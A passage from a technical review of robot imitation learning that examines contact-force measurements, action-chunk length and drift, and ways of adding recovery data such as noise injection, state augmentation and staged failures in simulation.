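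| Readings above 60 N | 4.6% | 2.0% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| Episodes with a reading above 60 N | 20% | 56% | 88% | 6% |
| Highest force | 8,452.5 N | 3,144.6 N | 7,349.0 N | 120.9 N |
| Median peak force | 105.4 N | 6.8 N | 8.4 N | 20.7 N |

The median peak forces in the last row conflict with the reported shares of episodes above 60 newtons for all three cloned policies. ACT's median of 105.4 newtons means that at least half of its episodes passed 60 newtons, but the table reports 20%. The medians for π0.5 and Diffusion Policy are 8.4 and 6.8 newtons, so at most half of each policy's episodes passed the limit, but the table reports 88% and 56%. Perhaps the median covers individual contacts instead of whole episodes, or perhaps one of the rows is wrong. Until that is cleared up, the fall in the median from 105.4 to 20.7 newtons, which Pang and colleagues mention prominently, is not a reliable measure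 of the training's effect.

If the episode shares are right, ACT seldom pressed too hard but continued for several seconds when it did, whereas π0.5 and Diffusion Policy often produced short bursts of excessive force. The overall share of readings does not show this difference. Fifty episodes of 300 steps give 15,000 readings. ACT exceeded 60 newtons in about 690 of them, spread over ten episodes, which is about seven seconds per affected episode. The same calculation gives under two seconds per affected episode for π0.5, over 44 episodes, and about one second for Diffusion Policy, over 28. Pang and colleagues suggest that the bursts may come from fluctuations in how these two policies generate actions.

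The maxima warrant even more caution. A force of 8,452 newtons is the weight of about 860 kg, far more than an ordinary research arm could exert. At a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, a steady push that hard would require a target more than 4 metres away. The reading comes from an episode in which ACT, in a state outside the demonstrations, pushed the probe into the table. In a rigid-body simulation neither the table nor the arm's links bend, so the contact solver has to stop the probe almost instantly, and the force it calculates depends on the simulator's time step and contact settings. A real arm would flex, reach its torque limits or trigger a protective stop. The episode is good evidence that the policy drove the probe into the table, but the peak is a poor estimate of how hard a real arm would hit. The share of readings above 60 newtons is less sensitive to a few extreme values,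 though stiff simulated contact can inflate it too.

### What a force penalty changed

Pang and colleagues produced PAC-ACT by training the cloned ACT further in the simulator with reinforcement learning. The reward gave points for each new region touched and a bonus for touching all four, and it deducted points for detours, jerky actions, a tilted probe, slowness and force outside the allowed range. ACT predicts 100 actions at once, so the training treated each group of eight executed actions as one decision and added up the rewards within it. To limit how much the policy changed, the training also penalised large differences between successive versions and reduced the reward when an action strayed from what the original ACT would have done.

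Success rose from 60% to 100%, and the average episode fell from 485 steps to 171. The share of force readings above 60 newtons fell from 4.6% to 0.1%. Pang and colleagues call this a 46-fold reduction, but because the 0.1% is rounded to one decimal place, the true factor could be from about 30 to 90. Three of the 50 episodes still exceeded the 60-newton limit, and the highest reading was twice that limit.

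It isn't clear how much of this came from the force penalty. A policy that aims better and finishes sooner has fewer chances to press on the wrong thing, whether or not its reward penalises force. Pang and colleagues also trained a version with the success bonus as the only environment reward, and it too reached 100%, but they don't report its forces, which would have helped isolate the penalty's effect. The recording period could also have lowered PAC-ACT's measured mean force. If the simulation kept running after the policy had finished, over 40% of its readings would come from after the task was done. Its mean force while working would then be nearer 7 newtons than 4, which is still well below the others.

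Another run used only the success bonus and removed the penalty on differences between successive versions of the policy. The policy stopped tracing the edge of the ring and instead touched several of its boundaries directly. At one point this shortcut succeeded 88.5% of the time, so rewarding completion alone can favour a different pattern of contact from the one people demonstrated.

PAC-ACT still has no force input when it runs. It learned motions that press less in the situations it was trained on, but it can't measure how hard it presses against an unexpected obstacle. The test varied only the ring's starting position, within the same 2 cm range as in training, so the low forces may not carry over to a ring at a different height.

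### Force copied from people and force caused by drift

A high force reading can have three causes. The demonstrators may have pressed hard, and the policy copied them. The policy may have drifted, so that its target position lies inside a solid object. Or the arm may have been making a corrective motion after a failure. Most tests report one force figure for the whole episode, so they don't separate these causes.

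The wiping experiments in *PhaForce* distinguish copying from drift fairly well. A real arm wiped a whiteboard with a sponge after 80 demonstrations with an average contact force of 18.7 newtons. Wang and colleagues tested each policy 20 times with the board at its original height and 20 times with it raised by 3 cm. They counted any force above 25 newtons as over-pressure.

| Policy | Original height: mean force | Original height: time above 25 N | Raised board: mean force | Raised board: time above 25 N |
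| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion Policy | 17.3 N | 21.5% | 46.2 N | 85.3% |
| Diffusion Policy with force input | 17.0 N | 16.8% | 44.6 N | 86.7% |
| PhaForce without fast correction | 15.1 N | 14.3% | 48.3 N | 80.3% |
| PhaForce | 12.3 N | 4.5% | 14.3 N | 7.0% |

At the original height, Diffusion Policy pressed about as hard as the operators it had learned from. It still applied more than 25 newtons for a fifth of its contact time, which Wang and colleagues attribute to small jitters in the operators' hands. The policy mostly copied this force from the demonstrations, and recording gentler ones would reduce it. The excessive force did not show up in the success rate, since the policy completed 95% of these trials.

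With the board raised, the same policy failed every time. It either pressed down until the arm stalled or dragged the sponge slowly under heavy friction. Its mean force rose by 28.9 newtons over 3 cm. If the policy kept aiming at the old height, and the arm and sponge are treated as a single spring, that increase implies a stiffness of about 960 newtons per metre. Nobody had demonstrated 46 newtons, so this force came from the mismatch between the target and the new surface. Wang and colleagues moved the board rather than waiting for the policy to drift, but a policy that drifts 3 cm too low over a fixed board would press too hard for the same reason.

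Force input made almost no difference on the raised board when the policy used it only to plan a chunk of actions. PhaForce plans chunks about six times a second and adds a separate correction 24 times a second. During wiping, the correction moves the robot's target position towards or away from the board until the force approaches 12 newtons. This raised the success rate on the raised board from zero to 85%. Because 12 newtons is below the demonstrators' average, part of the improvement at the original height comes from aiming for less force.

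Keeping excessive force out of the demonstrations is another way to rule out that a policy copied it. Brouwer, Citron and colleagues (2025), in *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing*, trained a robot to reach into a packed cabinet and pull out a box or a can. They first drove the arm into a plastic cup and a cardboard tea box until these broke, and used the results to set limits equivalent to 26 newtons of overall force or 6 newtons at one point of the touch sensors, each lasting 0.8 seconds. If an operator exceeded a limit, the recording ended and had to be repeated. The policy without force sensing learned from those same 100 gentle demonstrations, but still failed through excessive force far more often than the policies with it. Since no demonstration exceeded the limits, the excessive force must have arisen when the policy ran.

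In a simulated assembly task, Hu and colleagues saw a policy trained only on full demonstrations keep pressing two arms together with excessive force until the part went in. The run counted as a success, though it took unusually long for that policy. The policy never backed off or corrected its aim, so the run shows persistence rather than a retry. This is a single run without a force measurement.

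### Averages that leave out the failures

*ForceDelta-VLA* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar split between slow planning and fast correction on nine real tasks. A large model predicts a motion without using force, and a small network adjusts that motion using the last 100 milliseconds of force readings. On four of the tasks, removing the force-based adjustment lowered success from 85% to 70% on a single arm and from 75% to 57.5% on a two-armed robot. Mean peak force rose from 11.7 to 15.4 newtons on the single arm and from 12.8 to 17.1 newtons on the two-armed robot.

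These peak forces cover successful trials only. On the single arm, the averages leave out six of 40 trials for the full system and 12 of 40 for the version without the adjustment. Dong and colleagues report that in many failed insertions, the connector hit the rim or went in at a slight angle and jammed, the planned motion kept advancing, and the adjustment didn't pull back far enough to clear it. The highest forces probably occurred in those trials. If every failed trial had peaked at 60 newtons, a value chosen only for illustration, the averages over all trials would be 18.9 and 28.8 newtons, and the gap between the two versions would be about 10 newtons instead of 3.7.

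*ContactDP* (2026) reports force both for all episodes and for successes alone, which makes excessive force visible. Its image-only policy inserted three kinds of connector with a success rate of 58.7%, but its forces stayed close to those of a touch-aware policy, so a policy that aims poorly doesn't always push hard. The paper attributes the similar forces partly to a low-level controller that regulates force as well as position.

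Delay raises the force, as the spring equation predicts. When Dong and colleagues delayed updates to the planned motion by an extra 200 milliseconds in two insertion tasks, the mean peak force in successful trials rose by 3.7 newtons with the fast adjustment and by 9.6 newtons for the large model on its own. For comparison, a target moving at 2 cm per second travels 4 mm in 200 milliseconds, which adds 8 newtons at a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre. Unfamiliar objects had an even larger effect on ImplicitRDP, another policy that combines images and force. It succeeded in 16.7% of trials with new objects, and its mean peak force in those successes was 45.9 newtons, compared with about 15 newtons on the full set of tasks with familiar objects.

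### Isolating the force of the correction

None of these studies reports how hard a robot presses during a retry separately from the rest of the episode. Brouwer and colleagues come closest. For every moment when the measured force was above a limit, they checked how far the arm moved in the next 0.8 seconds, and counted less than half a centimetre as a failed reaction. The policy without force sensing often stayed put under high force, while the one with both kinds of force sensing tended to move away. This measure isolates what the robot does after a hard contact, but it counts any larger movement as a reaction, including one that presses on something else.

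The data needed to measure force during recovery more directly may already exist. In its plug tasks, *PhaForce* uses an arm with a force sensor and estimates at every control step whether the robot is approaching, searching, recovering, inserting or done. Grouping the force readings by these labels would give the distribution of forces during recovery. The accounts of jammed connectors, tilted rings and rotating steel bars describe corrective motions that went wrong, but they don't include force measurements.

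Engineers can use their own logs to separate the force of corrective motions from other force. The log needs to include the commanded position, the measured position and the force, preferably at the controller's rate, because ten readings a second can miss an impact that lasts 20 milliseconds. Each episode also needs two marks, one where the attempt failed and one where the robot either completed the step or stopped attempting it. Any force between those marks occurred during the robot's response to the failure. The engineer then has to check whether the arm reversed or changed its approach during that interval, or just kept advancing, as in the run that Hu and colleagues saw.

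Suppose the gripper presses on the table with at most 5 newtons in the demonstrations of picking up a cup. A robot that reaches 5 newtons on a clean first attempt is copying the demonstrations, while one that reaches 30 newtons on a first attempt because its target is 15 mm too low has drifted from them. If first attempts stay near 5 newtons but the regrasp of a fallen cup reaches 30, the corrective motion is the problem, and gentler demonstrations with an upright cup won't fix it. The offset between the gripper's target and actual positions at the start of the regrasp shows whether the robot was already commanding that force or built it up on the way down.

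Retries are rare, so the sample is usually small. If the cup slips in 2% of runs and the robot retries each time, 1,000 runs yield about 20 retries. Even if all 20 stay below the force limit, as many as 14% of retries could still exceed it, at 95% confidence.

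## Choosing a policy form that drifts less

The robot that never released its block had predicted the release every time, but it executed too little of each chunk to reach it. So a policy's behaviour depends partly on the form of its output, which an engineer can change without recording new demonstrations. The main choices are how many actions the policy predicts at once, how many the robot executes before the next observation, whether the policy computes one fixed answer or samples one, and whether the low-level controller receives positions or forces.

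### Where chunks came from

Action chunking took its present form in 2023, when Zhao, Kumar and colleagues introduced ACT in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, and Chi, Xu and colleagues introduced Diffusion Policy in a paper of that name. According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, earlier policies also predicted several actions ahead but typically executed only the first.

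The two 2023 papers gave several reasons for executing more actions per prediction. A robot that executes ten actions per prediction makes a tenth as many decisions during a task, so errors have fewer chances to feed into the next decision. Chunks of actions can also reproduce the pauses and smooth sequences in human motion, help the robot stick to one way of doing the task, and keep it moving while the network computes. Predicting further ahead might also teach the network better features. Later work has strengthened the argument about errors, but has also found other explanations for much of the benefit.

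### Why a long enough chunk can stop drift

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the arm alone kept 90% of a displacement at each step and the policy's reaction added 20% in the wrong direction, so the displacement grew by 10% per step. Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough chunks stop this kind of growth if the robot is stable without feedback.

The same example shows how. A policy that predicts a whole chunk still reacts in the wrong direction, but only to the displacement at the start of the chunk. Say the first action pushes the arm by 20% of that displacement, and each later push is 10% smaller than the one before. Meanwhile, the arm's own stability shrinks both the original displacement and the effect of every push. After ℓ actions, the original displacement has been multiplied by

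$$0.9^{\,\ell-1}\,(0.9 + 0.2\,\ell)$$

| Actions executed per chunk | Displacement multiplied by, per chunk | 1 mm becomes, after 60 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.10 | 304 mm |
| 4 | 1.24 | 25 mm |
| 10 | 1.12 | 2.0 mm |
| 20 | 0.66 | 0.29 mm |
| 30 | 0.32 | 0.11 mm |

The displacement shrinks from one chunk to the next if the robot executes at least 13 actions per chunk. Within a chunk, it rises to about 1.25 times its starting value on the fifth action, then falls.

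A similar calculation works for any system that meets the definition of incremental stability with constants C and ρ. If L limits how fast the policy's output changes with the state, a chunk multiplies the displacement by at most

$$C\rho^{\ell} + C^2 L\,\ell\,\rho^{\,\ell-1}$$

The first term is what remains of the original displacement, and the second is the combined effect of the ℓ wrong pushes. For large ℓ, the power of ρ shrinks faster than the factor ℓ grows. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with C and L, but it is very sensitive to ρ. A system with ρ = 0.99 needs chunks roughly ten times as long as one with ρ = 0.9.

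Zhang and colleagues conclude that the squared deviation from the demonstrator's path, capped at 1 for each step and summed over the task, is at most a constant times the policy's squared error on the demonstrations. The constant doesn't depend on the task's length.

The theorem requires a robot that is stable without feedback, a deterministic demonstrator who reacts only to the current state, and a policy whose output doesn't change too abruptly. The predicted chunks must also be ones that some policy would produce on some stable system, though not necessarily the real one. The shrinking pushes in the example meet this requirement. If every push stayed at 20% of the initial displacement, each chunk would leave the arm further off than before, whatever its length. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this condition, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation. An engineer can check it roughly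 by predicting chunks from two slightly displaced observations and seeing whether the later targets converge.

The length in the theorem is the number of actions executed, so a policy that predicts 30 actions but executes only one before predicting again belongs in the top row of the table.

### Evidence for the theorem

Zhang and colleagues tested how many actions of each predicted chunk to execute on the simulated tool-hanging task. They recorded 100 demonstrations from a deterministic policy with access to the full simulation state, so human habits and hidden information couldn't directly explain the results. The number of actions predicted had some effect, but executing slightly more of each chunk greatly improved success. Chunking performed very badly in HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure that isn't stable without feedback, as the theory suggests.

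Goyal's measurements make it less certain that the theorem explains the improvement. On the same tool-hanging task, an injected error clearly faded over 24 steps at only 1.4% of the demonstrated states and clearly grew at 31.3%. Errors clearly faded at no more than 5.5% of demonstrated states in any of the twelve tasks. These figures don't disprove stability, since the constant C allows an error to grow at first, but they offer little evidence that every disturbance eventually fades, as the theorem requires.

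Goyal's measurements suggest another advantage of longer chunks. On the block-lifting task, errors clearly grew at 69.7% of demonstrated states when measured over eight steps, but at only 21.1% over 24, because the growth tends to level off. A short chunk may therefore end while an error is still growing. Goyal disturbed each run only once, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when every new chunk adds its own error.

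Simchowitz and colleagues measured how far several kinds of policy strayed on the system they had built to make errors grow, in the direction where the demonstrator stays at zero. Plain cloning with squared error strayed furthest. A diffusion policy that predicted one action at a time strayed less, and executing chunks of 4 or 8 actions reduced the deviation further, though over long runs it was still larger than with random commands.

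### Old observations and short memories

A delayed policy can help separate the proposed benefits of chunking. At every step, it predicts a single action from an observation several steps old. It makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy and doesn't commit to a sequence of actions, so it can't benefit from fewer decisions or smoother plans. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, delayed policies did as well as chunked policies or better on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each.

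The operators' actions were also easiest to predict from the observation ten steps earlier, perhaps because people take time to react. In some other settings a fixed delay wasn't enough, but running the chunked network with randomly varying delays matched normal chunking in every setting tested. The paper compares this to an ensemble, a group of models whose errors partly cancel, because the network has learned to predict actions from observations of many ages.

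*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* attributes most of the benefit to policies' short memory. Many policies receive only the latest one or two camera images, while a human operator also acts on things those images don't show, such as how long the gripper has been waiting. The paper compared human demonstrations with those of scripted or trained demonstrators that used only information available to the policy. In a furniture-assembly task, policies trained on human data did best when they executed 6 of their 15 predicted actions before replanning. Policies trained on data from the scripted or trained demonstrators did best when they replanned after every action, as they did in three further tasks.

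Adding repeated alignment movements and pauses of hidden length to the furniture script made longer execution useful again. With short execution, policies typically hovered or kept aligning the part without inserting it. The failure to release the block is similar.

These results also cast doubt on what the tool-hanging experiment shows. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* suggests that the experiment's 100 demonstrations may have been too few. The demonstrator also succeeded only about 70% of the time, and discarding the failed runs may have made the remaining actions depend on history.

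If short memory is the problem, giving the policy more images should let it replan more often. The paper tested this on two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag, with 20 trials per setting.

| Task | Images the policy receives | 2 actions executed | 4 actions | 8 actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pill | 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Pill | 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
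| Paper | 2 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Paper | 8 | 85% | 70% | 55% |

In both tasks, executing eight actions worked best with two images, and executing two actions worked best with eight images. This reversal is more convincing than the difference between the best scores, because the 95% intervals for 75% and 90% on the pill task overlap widely. With 12 images, the best score on each task fell to 75%, probably because longer histories need more training data. The paper recommends trying four to eight images and executing correspondingly fewer actions.

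### One fixed answer or a sample

In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, the diffusion policy beat plain cloning even without action chunking. The usual explanation for such an advantage is that a generative policy, which turns random noise into an action, can represent several good ways of doing a task instead of averaging them.

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, tested this explanation on 28 benchmarks. They compared generative policies with deterministic ones that had the same network architectures but received zeros in place of noise. The two kinds performed about equally on most benchmarks. Generative policies were more than 5% better on only a handful, mostly high-precision tasks such as tool hanging. Performance depended far more on the choice of architecture than on whether the policy was generative.

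The generative policies' sampled actions formed a single cluster even where several routes were open. Replacing a sample with the average of 64 samples lowered success by only two to four percentage points on three tasks. Drawing new noise may therefore add little variety to a robot's retries.

Generative policies also outperformed deterministic ones on data from a deterministic demonstrator, but by a smaller margin. They succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 64% for deterministic policies. On the original human data, the figures were 78% and 58%. Variety in the human data may therefore still account for part of the gap there.

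Pan and colleagues attribute the advantage to computing the action in several steps, with a training target for each step and some noise during training. Their own policy does this in two steps, uses no noise at run time, and roughly matches the generative policies. When an observation is unfamiliar, policies of this kind stay closer to plausible actions than a network that computes the action in one step. That should help after a small drift, but it may not after a missed grasp, because carrying an empty gripper to the shelf is also a plausible action.

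### Positions or forces

The theorem requires an arm that is stable without feedback. Position targets provide this stability if they are fixed in space, but force commands do not. If a force command is wrong by 1 newton for half a second and the moving mass is 5 kg, the arm ends up 2.5 cm off in free space, ignoring friction, and is still moving at 10 cm per second. If the error lasts a full second, the arm ends up 10 cm off. Doubling the length of a chunk of force commands can therefore quadruple the position error. Chunking failed on HalfCheetah, which is controlled through joint torques, but HalfCheetah is a running figure, so the result may not fully carry over to a robot arm.

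During contact, force commands work better than position commands. If a force command is 1 newton too high, the robot presses on the table with 1 newton too much, whereas a position error causes a force error equal to the position error times the stiffness. A sensible compromise is to have the policy output position targets and let a faster controller adjust them from a force sensor during contact, as PhaForce does when it wipes a whiteboard.

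### Half a second without feedback

If a robot runs at 60 actions per second and executes half of the 60 actions its policy predicts, it goes 0.5 seconds between observations. In that time, a gripper moving at 0.1 metres per second travels 5 cm. If the gripper meets a rigid obstacle just after an observation, a controller with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre and no force limit will be pressing with 100 newtons by the next one. A cup that slips from the fingers just after an observation could fall 1.2 metres, enough to reach the floor from a table, before the policy receives another image. The network's computation time adds to this delay.

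Shortening the chunk limits this damage but may bring back the drift. In the one-dimensional example, the robot had to execute at least 13 actions per chunk. At 60 actions per second, that takes 0.22 seconds, long enough for the same gripper to build up 43 newtons of force against the obstacle. Slowing the gripper to 2 centimetres per second near contact reduces the force to about 9 newtons without changing the chunk.

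### Correcting within a chunk

Several recent methods aim to keep the long plan while still reacting to new observations. *Tube Diffusion Policy* (2026) adds local feedback to the actions inside a chunk for tasks that involve touch. *Action Chunking Proximal Policy Optimization with Feedback Correction* (2026) combines slow chunk planning with a fast corrective controller and uses reinforcement learning. These additions suit small errors, such as a plug that presses slightly too hard on one side. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* argues that the fast part usually receives fewer observations and stays tied to the slow plan. It can shift a grasp sideways, but it can't change the plan to go back for a cup that has rolled away.

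Real-time chunking lets the robot keep moving while the network computes the next chunk of actions. According to *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025), the method fixes the actions the robot will execute during that time, and the network fills in the rest of the chunk to fit them. This makes the motion smoother, but linking new actions to old ones also makes it harder for the robot to change plans suddenly.

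Other methods vary the executed length, for instance by replanning when the policy's predictions become uncertain. Goyal points out that a policy's uncertainty doesn't show whether the robot will amplify an error. Goyal trained a network on camera images and joint readings, and it could partly recognise states where errors grow. It scored between 0.63 and 0.94 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) on demonstrated states and states a policy had reached. It was much worse at predicting how fast errors would grow. Replanning in states where errors grow wouldn't necessarily help, because it rarely makes a growing error shrink.

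### Choosing a length by test

The executed length is a setting in the robot's software, so an engineer can test many values without retraining. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* reports that choosing it well can raise the success rate by tens of percentage points.

The required reaction time limits how many actions the policy can execute before it responds to a new observation. If a contact may add at most 20 newtons of force, the stiffness is 2,000 newtons per metre and the gripper moves at 0.1 metres per second, the policy has to respond within 1 cm of travel, or 0.1 seconds. That allows six actions at 60 per second, or three if the network takes 0.05 seconds to compute.

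The engineer can then compare the lengths below this limit, plus one or two longer ones for diagnosis, from the same starting positions. If the robot hovers or repeats an approach only at short lengths, the policy probably lacks memory. Adding a few past images or trimming pauses from the demonstrations may fix that. If the robot moves decisively but strays further from the path at short lengths than at long ones, the policy's reactions are probably amplifying its errors, and it needs training data from slightly off the path.

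Twenty trials per chunk length can rule out a bad setting but can't separate two good ones. Detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 75% with 80% probability takes about 150 trials at each length. The best of several noisy scores is also probably partly luck, so the engineer should repeat the top two settings with fresh trials. In some trials, someone should move the cup just after the robot starts a chunk, because slow reactions may not show up when nothing unexpected happens.

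## Adding recovery data without running the policy

Engineers can create training data for states just off the demonstrated path before the policy ever controls the robot. They can disturb the demonstrator, alter existing recordings, or stage failures and record the recoveries.

| Approach | Main cost | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disturb the demonstrator | New demonstrations, some of which the disturbance spoils | Shows how to correct small errors, but seldom a slipped grasp |
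| Alter existing recordings | Extra training and tuning | Produces situations that could not occur physically |
| Stage failures | A simulator with a motion planner, or hours of an operator's time | Covers only the failures somebody thought of |

### Disturbing the demonstrator

Laskey, Lee and colleagues proposed noise injection for imitation learning in *DART* (2017). Software adds random noise to the demonstrator's commands, which pushes the robot off the path, and the recording shows how the demonstrator brings it back. DART shapes the noise to resemble the errors of the current policy, which takes repeated rounds of training and recording. Zhang and colleagues argue that noise of a fixed size, equally strong in every direction, is enough. Their version takes a single round:

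1. Record some of the demonstrations normally.
2. In the others, add a small random offset to each command before the robot executes it.
3. Store the command the demonstrator gave, without the offset, together with the state the robot was in.
4. Train on all the recordings with ordinary behaviour cloning.

Storing the disturbed commands rather than the demonstrator's own would train the policy to reproduce the noise. On HalfCheetah, the simulated running figure, this badly hurt the policy's performance when the noise averaged about 0.4 on an action scale from −1 to 1. The same amount of noise improved the policy when the demonstrator's own commands were the targets.

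The undisturbed demonstrations are needed too. A disturbed robot almost never travels exactly along the clean path, so if every recording contains noise throughout, the correct actions on that path remain uncertain. Zhang and colleagues prove that this uncertainty can cause a squared deviation proportional to the fourth power of the noise scale, whichever learning algorithm is used.

Their main theorem assumes that half of the demonstrations are disturbed. Let D be the squared deviation from the demonstrator's path, capped at 1 per step and summed over a task of T steps. Let E be the policy's squared error on the combined recordings, also summed over the task, and σ the noise scale. Then

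$$D \;\le\; \text{constant} \times \frac{T}{\sigma^2} \times E$$

The constant doesn't depend on T, so errors can no longer grow exponentially with the length of the task. Unlike the theorem for action chunks, this one doesn't require the robot to be stable without feedback, but the demonstrator must keep it stable. The robot, the demonstrator and the policy must also respond smoothly, and the noise must stay below a limit that depends on how smooth they are.

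Noise works because it enters through the same commands as the policy's errors. In directions where the robot amplifies command errors, noise moves it a long way, so the recordings cover those directions well. The policy's errors hardly grow in the directions that noise hardly reaches.

In the experiments, one round of noise did about as well on HalfCheetah as DART and DAgger, which both depend on the learner's errors. On Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, these two interactive methods could do worse than one round of noise. But the demonstrators were trained policies, which can respond at every step, and neither task involves handling objects.

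The claim that interaction with the learner is unnecessary is well supported for small errors in smooth motion, but not for a cup that slips out of the gripper, because contact breaks the smoothness assumption. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much repeated interaction would add, and they caution that equal noise in every direction may be unsuitable for highly dexterous tasks.

### Setting the noise scale

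Suppose that the demonstrator's corrections leave 90% of any displacement after each step, and that the noise adds a random displacement with standard deviation *s*. The displacements then settle at a standard deviation of

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{1-0.9^2}} \approx 2.3\,s$$

Suppose the grasp tolerates an error of 5 mm in either direction, and the policy should learn what to do when it is 8 mm off, as in the cup example. If the noise is normally distributed, the numbers are as follows.

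| Noise per step | Spread of displacements | Recorded steps at least 8 mm off | Grasps that miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 mm | 0.5 mm | Practically none | Practically none |
| 1 mm | 2.3 mm | 0.05% | 3% |
| 2 mm | 4.6 mm | 8% | 28% |
| 4 mm | 9.2 mm | 38% | 59% |

With 0.2 mm of noise, even a hundred extra demonstrations would show almost nothing new. With 4 mm, most first attempts fail. Noise of 2 mm covers the 8 mm error reasonably well but still spoils more than a quarter of the grasps.

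One way to save those grasps is to switch the noise off ten steps before the fingers close, which is a third of a second at 30 steps per second. The spread then shrinks from 4.6 to 1.6 mm, and only about 0.2% of grasps miss. But the recordings then contain few large displacements just before the grasp, where the policy needs them most.

The operator can also leave the noise on and try again after missing a grasp. This records a retry after a real missed grasp, which may be more useful than many small corrections. A team that discards every demonstration with a failed attempt would lose these retries.

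A person reacts with a delay, so the arm would probably stray further than the values in the table. It makes sense to record five or ten trial demonstrations, measure the actual spread and adjust the noise before recording the rest.

### Altering the recorded robot state

Pomerleau shifted road images to create views from a van that was off course. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (Park and Lee, 2026) applies a similar idea to robot arms. Its method, PARS, changes the recorded joint and gripper readings but not the description of the surrounding scene.

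Suppose a recording shows a joint moving from 0.50 to 0.70 radians over ten steps. PARS might change the starting value to 0.55 and have the policy predict its usual chunk of 20 actions. The training loss ignores the first ten actions and compares only the last ten with the recorded positions. Each action is a change in joint angle, so the policy has to move the joint by about 0.15 radians instead of 0.20 in the first ten steps, but it can take any path. The policy also trains on the unaltered recordings.

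Ordinary noise augmentation alters the readings in the same way but keeps the recorded actions as the target for all 20 steps. This mainly teaches the policy to ignore the disturbance, whereas PARS teaches it to return to the path by the middle of the chunk.

Flow-matching and diffusion policies need an extra step because their loss applies to a whole noisy chunk. For these policies, PARS generates a chunk with the current policy, adjusts it until its later part fits the recording, and uses the result as the training target.

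Park and Lee tested six policies on 51 simulated tasks from the RLBench benchmark. They trained a separate policy for each task on 100 demonstrations from a motion planner and ran it for 50 episodes. Each policy executed all 20 actions before observing again.

| Policy | No altered data | Ordinary noise augmentation | PARS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flow matching | 58.0% | 60.0% | 66.9% |
| Streaming Flow Policy | 49.8% | 46.7% | 61.6% |
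| Transformer | 57.4% | 59.3% | 67.7% |
| ACT | 58.8% | 60.0% | 68.2% |
| Diffusion Policy | 47.6% | 46.2% | 56.0% |
| KDPE, which picks among Diffusion Policy's samples | 53.5% | 56.7% | 60.2% |

They also checked whether the gains came with recovery behaviour. They took observations in which the policies without PARS had strayed furthest from the demonstrations, and compared the motions predicted with and without PARS. For four of the six policies, the motion predicted with PARS ended closer to a demonstrated arm position than it started. For the other two, Diffusion Policy and KDPE, it ended further away, but by much less than without PARS.

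The success rates probably overstate the benefit somewhat, because Park and Lee searched for the best PARS settings on each task and reported only the best result. The comparison with ordinary noise augmentation is fairer, since they tuned that for each task too. PARS also lowered the success rate on some tasks. On a task with several buttons to push, it fell from 90% to 44% for the transformer and from 100% to 68% for ACT.

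These policies received exact object positions instead of images. With cameras, the altered readings would not match the image. Changing a joint reading by 0.1 radians shifts the calculated position of a gripper half a metre from the joint by 5 cm, but the image would still show the gripper in its original position. An engineer would have to alter the image as well or hope that the policy works despite the mismatch.

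*CCIL* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a learned model of the local dynamics to generate corrective labels, which are actions that should lead from a nearby state back towards the recorded ones. In Park and Lee's tests, CCIL succeeded in 1.2% of episodes on average, compared with 0.5% for plain cloning. This is weak evidence about the labels, because both policies predicted one action at a time, and the best of the six single-action methods Park and Lee tested reached only 9.8%. A more basic concern is that a learned model is least reliable where a small displacement determines whether the gripper touches something.

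### Generating failures in a simulator

A simulator can make the robot fail on purpose, producing situations that noise and altered joint readings usually won't, such as a cup lying on its side. *FailSafe* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) automates this for tasks that a motion planner can solve by moving the arm through a series of poses.

FailSafe shifts or rotates a pose in the correct motion, or freezes the arm for a while, and keeps the run only if the task then fails. It pairs a pose from the failed motion with one from the correct motion and treats the difference as a corrective action. Then it replays the task through both poses and keeps the correction only if the robot succeeds. For picking, pushing and stacking cubes, this produced about 131,000 examples of failures with corrections. Lin and colleagues added 56,000 examples without failures.

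This data was used to train a separate vision-language model with 7 billion parameters on 32 high-end graphics processors, rather than to retrain the robot policies. Every ten steps, this model takes control and checks for a failure. If it finds one, it moves the arm before returning control to the policy. On the three cube tasks, the model raised the average success rate of OpenVLA from 14.7% to 37.3%, of π0-FAST from 78.7% to 82.7% and of OpenVLA-OFT from 90.7% to 98.7%.

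All the success rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 trials per task. The improvements for the two stronger policies may therefore reflect a difference of only a few trials. On separate test data, the model correctly identified whether there was a failure in 91% of cases, but the direction of its corrections was only roughly right. In one run that Lin and colleagues show, OpenVLA's arm had nearly stopped moving and the correction got it moving again. A random push might have done the same, but they don't compare the model with random pushes.

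### Training the policy on staged failures

In *RePO-VLA*, Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) train the policy itself to recover. They also built FRBench, which generates failures for training and testing. In simulation, FRBench makes the gripper close too early, open during a lift, aim a few centimetres off or arrive at the wrong angle. A planner given full information about the scene then recovers from the error. Of 16,912 attempts to inject an error, 6,392 produced a recovery that passed their checks.

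Some of the simulated data came from failures of trained policies, so the method partly depends on running a policy. On the real robot, operators steered the arms into a bad state and back out of it. They recorded 50 such recoveries per task alongside 200 ordinary demonstrations.

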